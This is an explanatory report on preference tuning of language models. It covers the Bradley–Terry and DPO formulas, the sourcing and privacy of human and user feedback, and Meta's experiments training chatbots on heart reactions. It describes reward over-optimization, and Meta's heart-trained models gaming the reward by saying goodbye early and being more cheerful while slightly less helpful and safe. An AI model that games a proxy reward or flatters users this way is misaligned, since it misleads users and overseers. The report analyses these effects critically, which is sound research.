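# Preference tuning in universities and companies: data access, evaluation metrics and replication

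## What is preference tuning, and what does it need?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or other models used in their place, mark which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tunes it on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) before preference tuning. OpenAI used the technique for InstructGPT in 2022 and described it as crucial to the first ChatGPT.

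The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a language model's output before and after further training. Given the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained only to predict the next word, continues with George W. Bush's name and then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that change. Lambert credits preference tuning mainly with changes in style, and with a smaller gain in ability.

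Developers use comparisons because many qualities can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* slides illustrate this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Few people could write a rule for deciding which poem is better, or write a better poem themselves, but most readers can choose between the two.

### One prompt, from judgement to updated model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make one preference pair.

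"Chosen" means only that a person preferred this answer to the other one in the pair, and both answers may be right or wrong. The pair also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training step used only which answer they preferred.

In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the next step is to build a reward model. The developer takes a language model, removes its output layer and puts in a layer that produces a single number, the score of an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

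P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.0 and the Zuma answer 0.0. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the user picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the user picked Zuma.

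This severely simplifies human judgement by putting every quality of an answer on one scale and assuming that all judges share it. Lambert objects that preferences drift over time, depend on framing and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues add that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that a model that doesn't account for these differences can produce biased scores. The reward model's predictions are closer to an average of the judges' preferences than to any one person's.

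The language model itself changes in the last step. Its training objective is to maximize

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The model being trained is π, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. E means the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, π_ref. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was in the starting model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points of reward. Training should make that change only if the answer's reward is high enough to offset the penalty.

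Most early systems optimized this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model in small steps. The model writes an answer to the question about South Africa, the reward model scores it, the algorithm subtracts the penalty, and an update makes high-scoring answers a little more likely. Training repeats this over many prompts. It takes a lot of computation because the model has to keep writing new answers and several large networks have to run side by side.

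Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solved for r, the same equation expresses the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

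loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

In this DPO loss, y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, π(y_w | x) is the probability that the model gives the chosen answer to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The other symbols mean the same as before. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get larger updates.

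Rafailov and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, reported that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is appealing in practice because it runs on a fixed file of preference pairs, which someone else may have collected.

### Whose answers the judges saw

Neither answer in the PRISM pair came from a model that anyone is likely to be training now. A model that would never give a two-word answer learns little from seeing "Jacob Zuma" rejected, and the data don't include the mistakes it often makes. Developers therefore want on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers from the model in training or a close predecessor. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly covers only answers from the newest version of the model. In *Preference Data*, a chapter in the online edition of his book, Lambert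 uses it more loosely for answers from the current family of models, and acknowledges that the need for such data "is not well documented".

The evidence he cites comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which ran PPO with 17 different reward models on the same starting model, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. The results below leave out three poor reward models from a set that the team had spoiled by reversing labels.

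| Reward model | Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Language model's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with judgements on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, with judgements on other prompts only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The most accurate reward models improved the language model least. In the most closely controlled comparison, two reward models were trained on the same judgements, with the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the data. The one built on Tülu raised the language model's score to 60.4, while the one built on Llama Instruct raised it only to 54.5, barely above where it started. Tülu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model was not enough to make the second reward model effective.

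In the clean comparison, the reward models started from different models but were trained on the same answers, so the result is not quite evidence for on-policy data as usually understood. Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, overstates the result when he cites it for the claim that the answers themselves should come from the model being trained.

Experiments that do vary the source of the answers give more mixed results. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a weak model, Mistral 7B after light fine-tuning, scored higher on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when DPO used pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when it used Mistral's own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through instruction tuning, did better with pairs of their own (on-policy) answers. Perhaps a weak model gains most from seeing good answers, while a competent one gains most from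 having its own errors pointed out. The kind of task seems to matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) uses DPO throughout and changes only the data; on-policy pairs help mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference in creative writing.

So the advantage is real for models that are already good, but its size is uncertain. Each new version of the model makes the old judgements a little more out of date, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods need frequent access to a human or artificial judge during training. A cheaper compromise is to generate one batch of answers from the current model before training, have them judged, and mix them with older data.

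### Over-optimization

A reward model learns from people's choices to predict which responses they prefer, but its predictions are imperfect. A language model trained hard enough to maximize the predicted reward will learn to produce responses that score well because of the reward model's errors, so the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. This is over-optimization, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

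Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human public. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and language models then trained against the small ones. The team could read off both scores at every stage. The small model's score went up and stayed up, whereas the gold score rose, peaked and declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(α − β log d). Under best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, it followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. (α and β here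 are fitted constants; this β is not the penalty weight of the RLHF objective.)

In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though the team warned that other settings might change this. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one.

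DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments of the answers replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

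In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the gain over the starting model grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this law closely. Returns diminish sharply, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The derivation assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, without knowledge of which answers are good, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains, collects new comparisons on the improved model and trains again. No people labelled pairs in this study or in Gao's, so the curves describe how one model departs from another model's preferences, and human preferences may be messier.

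### Who judges, and who trains

The judgements come from three sources. Companies pay annotators, often through specialist vendors, to compare answers according to written instructions. They also collect judgements from users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side, and many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Depending on the product, a company may train on these clicks or use them only to compare models. The third source is AI feedback, where a language model chooses between the answers. For example, the preference data behind Tülu 3 8B consists of about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. According to Lambert, many teams new to the field use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in those companies' latest models.

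Access to these sources separates academic groups from industrial ones. An academic group is a university team or a non-profit laboratory without a mass-market product, and an industrial group belongs to a company that sells or distributes models at scale. Lambert estimates the data budget for serious RLHF at between $100,000 and $1 million, more than the groups behind open models could afford.

Ai2 counts as academic here, though it has more engineers and computing power than most university departments. It publishes nearly everything, and *Tulu 3* (2024) came with models, datasets and code. Its public demo has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but it is a research demo rather than a consumer product. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba count as industrial, though they publish the weights of their Llama and Qwen models. Anyone can download and tune those models, but the companies mostly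 don't release the human judgements used to train them. NVIDIA is a partial exception because it has released human preference datasets under the name HelpSteer.

Papers written jointly by universities and companies are harder to classify, so it is useful to look at the data they use. RewardBench 2 has authors from Ai2, the University of Washington and Cohere, a company that sells language models, but it uses public preference data and prompts from a research project called WildChat, so it belongs with academic work. Even a purely academic paper may use models and prompts from industry. Aouad and colleagues all work at MIT, but they use a reward model from NVIDIA as their gold judge, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 as their small reward models, and prompts from Arena, the public site where visitors vote between anonymous models.

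The algorithms are no longer much of a barrier. The DPO loss fits on one line, and Ai2's code for PPO is free to download. Groups differ far more in how many preference judgements they can get, who makes them, and whether they concern the group's own model's current answers. They also differ in how they can tell whether the model improved. The reward model's score can't show this, because it rises during both over-optimization and real progress. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is not a safe substitute either, as the Llama-based reward models showed; Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A company with a popular product can give the new model to some of its users at random and watch what they do. An academic group has to find another judge, usually a language model.

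## Where do companies get their preference data?

Companies get human preference judgements from paid annotators and from users of their products. Paid judgements are expensive and slow to collect, but they give the company more control because it chooses the prompts and sets the standard that annotators apply. User judgements cost little each, and a company can collect enormous numbers of them if its product is popular and users don't opt out of data sharing in their privacy settings.

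### Buying judgements from a vendor

Few buyers of preference data describe the experience publicly. One who does is Lambert, who commissioned human data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and later worked at Ai2. His chapter on preference data follows a purchase from start to finish. It is one buyer's account of a fast-moving market, and he expects the process to become more automated.

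A company buying preference data first needs a vendor with spare capacity. Vendors such as Scale AI recruit and manage the annotators, and they can't serve every customer in busy periods. Lambert found that personal connections mattered and that vendors gave priority to large budgets and well-known brands. They often discounted a customer's first batches in the hope of later orders. Some didn't deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The default contract often forbids the buyer to release the data openly, sometimes in the fine print, so a buyer who wants to publish the data has to negotiate permission.

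Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the annotators, whose decisions are later used to train the reward model. The instructions are long and set priorities for awkward cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, for example, gave pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Those aims can conflict, as when the friendlier of two answers contains a wrong date, so the annotator needs to know which aim comes first.

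Good instructions don't remove every bias. Judges can give disproportionate weight to an answer's opening words, and people tend to favour answers that agree with them. Lambert points out that buyers often wouldn't think to cover such habits in their labelling criteria. Judges also favour long and formatted answers, though developers can detect and correct for these biases more easily.

Timing is the next difficulty, because buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Vendors plan their workforce much as AI companies plan the use of their computers, so a buyer whose model isn't ready can't always postpone the work by a month. Buyers want the judgements while the model being judged, or a closely related one, is still in training, because judgements of an outdated model are less useful.

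During collection, the buyer hosts its current model on a server so annotators can talk to it. Longer conversations usually continue from the answer the annotator chose. Anthropic says its human reviewers evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the over-optimization study at OpenAI, with inspiring the still unsettled question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. Someone who asks a leading question may reward the answer that flatters them, but a separate judge would have to respond in real time for the conversation to continue.

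The vendor delivers the judgements in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract, worth about $500,000 and lasting around six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, checking where annotators have misread the task and narrowing the instructions. It expects to discard a larger share of these early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

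That price works out to roughly $83,000 a week over six weeks. If the buyer had to discard the first two weeks, the four usable batches would cost $125,000 each, or 50% more.

The schedule is also harder for inexperienced teams. The buyer has to train on each batch and evaluate the result within days to tell the vendor what to change, so it needs a working RLHF pipeline before the first batch arrives. A first-time team may reach the last weeks with no measurable gain and still have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Even experienced teams waste data. Lambert thinks it likely that companies have spent millions of dollars on preference datasets that never contributed to a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of doing business.

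Buying written answers for supervised fine-tuning is less urgent than buying preference data. People write those answers, so they don't become outdated when the model changes.

### What Meta spent

Meta published more about its early purchases of preference data than most companies did. For Llama 2, released in 2023, it collected the data in 14 stages. It retrained the model on the results about five times, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects (2024). In the same post, Lambert counts six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1 and four for NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B. He suspects that the rounds were largely practical, because the vendor delivered the data in instalments and a series of small training runs let the team check its progress before committing to a final one.

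In that post, Lambert estimated that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for the final model alone. This is an informed outsider's guess based on the Llama 2 numbers and "rumors", and it is now two years old. If it is roughly right, Meta bought the equivalent of at least 20 to 40 of the small contracts described above.

Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, explained in an interview why Meta spent its money on comparisons. He said they cost less than written demonstrations and generally led to better performance, and that he would spend his entire alignment data budget on them. By 2024, models could write better demonstrations than people for many tasks, but people could still usefully say which of two answers they preferred. In the recipe Lambert described that year, comparisons were the only part that still came from humans.

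NVIDIA tried replacing much of that part too, using synthetic data for Nemotron 340B. Lambert noted that people generally didn't think the model was as strong as Meta's. But this is weak evidence for the value of human judgement, since the two companies' models differed in many other ways.

The 2024 estimate is a poor guide to what a leading company spends on comparisons today, because the market has changed. In the 2026 edition of his chapter, Lambert names two other main uses for human data: writing the prompts for later training, and producing tasks that are still difficult for the best models. Vendors now also supply environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practise a task.

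### Judgements from users

A company with a chat product can also collect side-by-side choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks from its users. Users want the answers to their prompts, which gives them knowledge that a paid annotator lacks, but they have no instructions and little reason to read carefully. Lambert saved one of the pairs that ChatGPT showed him, and the two answers were so similar in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from a choice between them.

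Scale can make up for some of that noise. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A year earlier, the figure was 700 million, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers. The study cites estimates that the six companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market and that ChatGPT alone had more than half.

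If one ChatGPT user in ten thousand pressed a thumb button once a week, OpenAI would receive 120,000 judgements every week. Lambert's old rule of thumb for a whole RLHF project was 100,000 comparisons. The response rate is invented, and a thumbs-up on one answer carries less information than a choice between two. People who press the buttons may also have different tastes from people who don't. Still, even a tiny response rate at this scale would produce more judgements than a company could easily buy from a vendor.

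What a company may do with these reactions depends on its terms of service. Until Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training on new and resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps users' data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they refuse. The change did not apply to business, government and education accounts or to any use through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

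Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but training was switched on by default. The Decoder (2025) published a screenshot of the pop-up that existing users saw, which had a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch already turned on. It called the design a dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, and argued that it fell short of European rules on consent. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported from the policy text that Anthropic had moved from opt-in to opt-out. Users could still control the setting when Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced a further revision in July 2026.

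The other large providers also train on consumer chats by default. OpenAI explains its settings in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Google explains its own in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents, reproduces Anthropic's clause on feedback. The table's information on Meta comes from King and colleagues and from Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

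| Product | Are an adult's personal chats available for training by default? | How to refuse | What happens to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity" | Google may use it with the last 24 hours of chats, even after an opt-out |
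| Claude | Yes, on Free, Pro and Max | Turn off the training setting | Anthropic may use the reported material, even after an opt-out |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route found in May 2025 | Meta collects it along with prompts and answers |

The last column matters most for preference tuning. Users who have opted out of training at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can still release data for training by sending feedback, and at OpenAI a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is enough to release the entire conversation. The companies can therefore still get explicit judgements from people whose ordinary chats they have agreed not to train on. Anthropic also applies its five-year retention period to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

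Users' options for keeping their data out of Meta's AI training depend on where they live. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, although users elsewhere could keep their chatbot conversations out of future training by deleting them. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would soon train on EU users' questions to Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and said that people could object to the use of their public data.

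Google's notice also shows how a company can combine the two sources. Human reviewers, some employed by outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats, assess whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. The original answer and the reviewer's version would make a natural preference pair, although Google doesn't specify that it trains on them in that form. The company thus has both real users' questions and trained judges, while a laboratory without a product would have to find the questions elsewhere.

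Business customers mostly don't contribute preference data. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from the API by default, though API customers can opt in. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying organizations get privacy automatically and consumers have to ask for it. Judgements from consumer accounts may therefore underrepresent the kinds of work that people do mainly through an employer's account.

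Companies may still use some data from consumers who have opted out. During sessions in Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted-access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, the company may use content from personal accounts to improve its models regardless of the account's general setting. Anthropic makes a similar exception for conversations it flags for safety review.

### What the terms do and don't establish

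The Stanford team reviewed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Six were from OpenAI: the main privacy policy, an addendum and four help pages. The team concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, but their comparison table marks Amazon's practice as "Not Specified" because Amazon's written policies didn't address the matter. The team relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, which says the company may review and retain interactions to improve its AI models.

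King and colleagues also read "may" as "does", assuming that a company uses chat data in a given way unless it rules that use out. This assumption makes sense for a user deciding what to type, but it is weaker evidence about how a model was trained. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, dated March 2026, OpenAI states outright that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

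Even that statement leaves it unclear whether conversations are used for preference tuning. A conversation might supply a prompt for paid annotators, an example for supervised fine-tuning, a judgement for a reward model, or training data for a filter that detects abuse. The terms permit training in general, without distinguishing among these uses. The next section covers the few cases in which companies have described how user signals enter training.

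### What companies keep private

Leading companies don't publish their main collections of human comparisons. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. He named NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release.

Annotator instructions are even scarcer. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, OpenAI released the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it himself. Other material has become public by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reported on documents leaked from a vendor working on Claude, and mentioned an earlier leak at Scale AI. A leaked list of websites partly shows how annotators checked facts, but it can't replace the full instructions for comparing answers.

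New disclosure rules have revealed little about the balance between human and AI feedback. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and from "human trainers and researchers", and synthetic data. Meta mentions "human ratings" among the labels it may apply, and gives the amount of data only as trillions of tokens for a typical model. These pages show that both companies use human input and synthetic data, but not how many comparisons came from people or from another model.

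PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, kept close to the statute's wording and left out details of individual datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks other developers will probably copy them. Mondaq notes that the act sets no specific penalty for noncompliance. xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the act took effect. Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI issued a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) for its current flagship model. Such a summary may inform regulators and rights holders, but it can't be used to train a reward model.

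Companies have two main reasons for secrecy, and for user conversations, the stronger one is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, families and work, and these details can identify someone even after a company has removed the name. King and colleagues at Stanford cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from chats the workers shared. King and colleagues also note that OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. A company that released millions of chats with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks would take the same risk on a far larger scale.

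Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding data from paid annotation. Annotators can write prompts for the job and agree in advance to publication, and their instructions contain no private user information. Disclosing what share of comparisons came from people would not harm anyone's privacy either. Competition is the more likely reason. PYMNTS reports that companies regard dataset details as commercially sensitive, and preference data are expensive to collect and useful to competitors. Competitors could also learn from the instructions what kind of answers a company is trying to produce. Some companies may also be unable to publish the data because a vendor's contract forbids it.

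This secrecy makes it harder to reuse the data and to explain why models behave as they do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and anyone can compare it with ChatGPT's behaviour. When the two differ, an outsider can't tell whether the annotators had different instructions, ignored the ones they had, or gave sound judgements that training then distorted. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited.

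## How do companies train and test on signals from live users?

Companies' terms allow them to train on users' reactions, but few companies have explained how they do it. Two papers from Meta and a post-mortem from OpenAI are among the most detailed accounts. The companies haven't released the conversations or reactions behind these accounts, so outsiders can check the reasoning and arithmetic but not the underlying counts.

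A company can use a user signal during training, by building a reward model that predicts it, and after training, in an A/B test. In the test, the company randomly assigns users to the new model or the old one, then compares how often each group reacts, returns or keeps chatting. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the model they use, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. The test doesn't reveal why users behaved differently, though, and a flattering answer can raise the same numbers as a useful one.

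### Training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward.

The team first compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first trying Meta AI. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may leave more hearts and also come back more.

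The link is also small in practice. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so an increase of ten percentage points would be huge. The largest increase the team later achieved was 0.028 percentage points. If the ratio counts hearts per message, and if hearts cause people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

A random sample of a million messages would contain only about a thousand hearts, so the team assembled a million training examples in which 10% had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages of ordinary traffic, which a research demo handling 10,000 messages a day would need about 27 years to gather.

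Users also give a heart to a single answer, with no rejected alternative, so the data aren't preference pairs. Meta's reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer will receive a heart. Most of its negative examples are answers that nobody reacted to, whether users liked them or not. To test how much the missing pairs matter, the team trained on a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic after removing one answer from each pair. Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers fell by only 3%, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

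On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model scored an answer with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at separating factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

Before training a chatbot on the scores, the team checked whether the scores predicted live users' behaviour. Ten candidate models answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each model's average score with the change in how often users gave it a heart in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Meta can use such a score to reject a bad model before users see it. But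 the team had not directly optimized any of the ten models for hearts, so the correlation doesn't rule out over-optimization once training on the score begins.

The team then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, each with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one that the relevant reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three.

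| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave those differences unchanged but turn the 16% into 2%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average scores predict that annotators would prefer the moderate model's answer to the baseline's about 48% of the time, and the aggressive model's about 44% of the time. The aggressive model did worse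 on ordinary usefulness, and both models broke safety rules slightly more often, so the paper's claim to have raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is too generous.

The new models differed mostly in tone. They were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their answers hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

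The models trained on heart reactions also began saying goodbye before users had finished the conversation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, the user greets the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive model says goodbye each time. The team saw this repetition only in the aggressive model, but the moderate model's rate of "bye" also nearly tripled, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

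Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and recommending the moderate one. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. A friendly "bye" would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

### How much traffic a live test needs

The rarity of hearts affects testing as well as training. Suppose the old model receives hearts on a share p₁ of its answers and the new one on a share p₂. The number of prompts that each model has to answer is roughly

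n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For a 10% relative lift from a base rate of 0.1%, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0011. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0021 / 0.00000001, or about 1.6 million prompts for each model.

Smaller improvements quickly require more data to detect because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a 28% lift takes about 230,000 prompts per model, and a 1% lift takes about 158 million. Common signals require much less data. If half of all users continued the chat after an answer, detecting a 10% relative lift in that rate would take about 1,600 answers per model. This helps explain why a company might prefer a vague signal that it sees constantly to a clear but very rare one.

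Meta's test used at least a million prompts per model. The baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280. With that many prompts, the test had somewhat less than 60% power to detect a 10% increase, so detecting the moderate model's improvement was partly luck.

The moderate result has another problem. Meta randomly assigned users, but its significance test treated every prompt as independent. One user can leave many hearts, so the test understates the uncertainty in the counts. The reported p-value was 0.034. If this clustering raised the variance by about 17%, the result would no longer pass the usual 5% threshold. The 28% lift would still pass after a correction of that size.

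The hypothetical research demo, with 10,000 prompts a day, would need about eleven months to run one test for a 10% lift. The group running it would probably have replaced the model by then.

### CharacterFlywheel

Meta took a more cautious approach to user signals in another product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind it, all descended from Llama 3.1. Meta tested the first seven mainly before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

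Each version began with conversations from the previous one. The team filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and limited any single character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compared alternative answers by how engaging they were, and the team trained reward models on these comparisons. Training then combined supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO and reinforcement learning. The team used DPO to patch urgent safety or style problems, whereas many public recipes use it as the main preference-tuning method.

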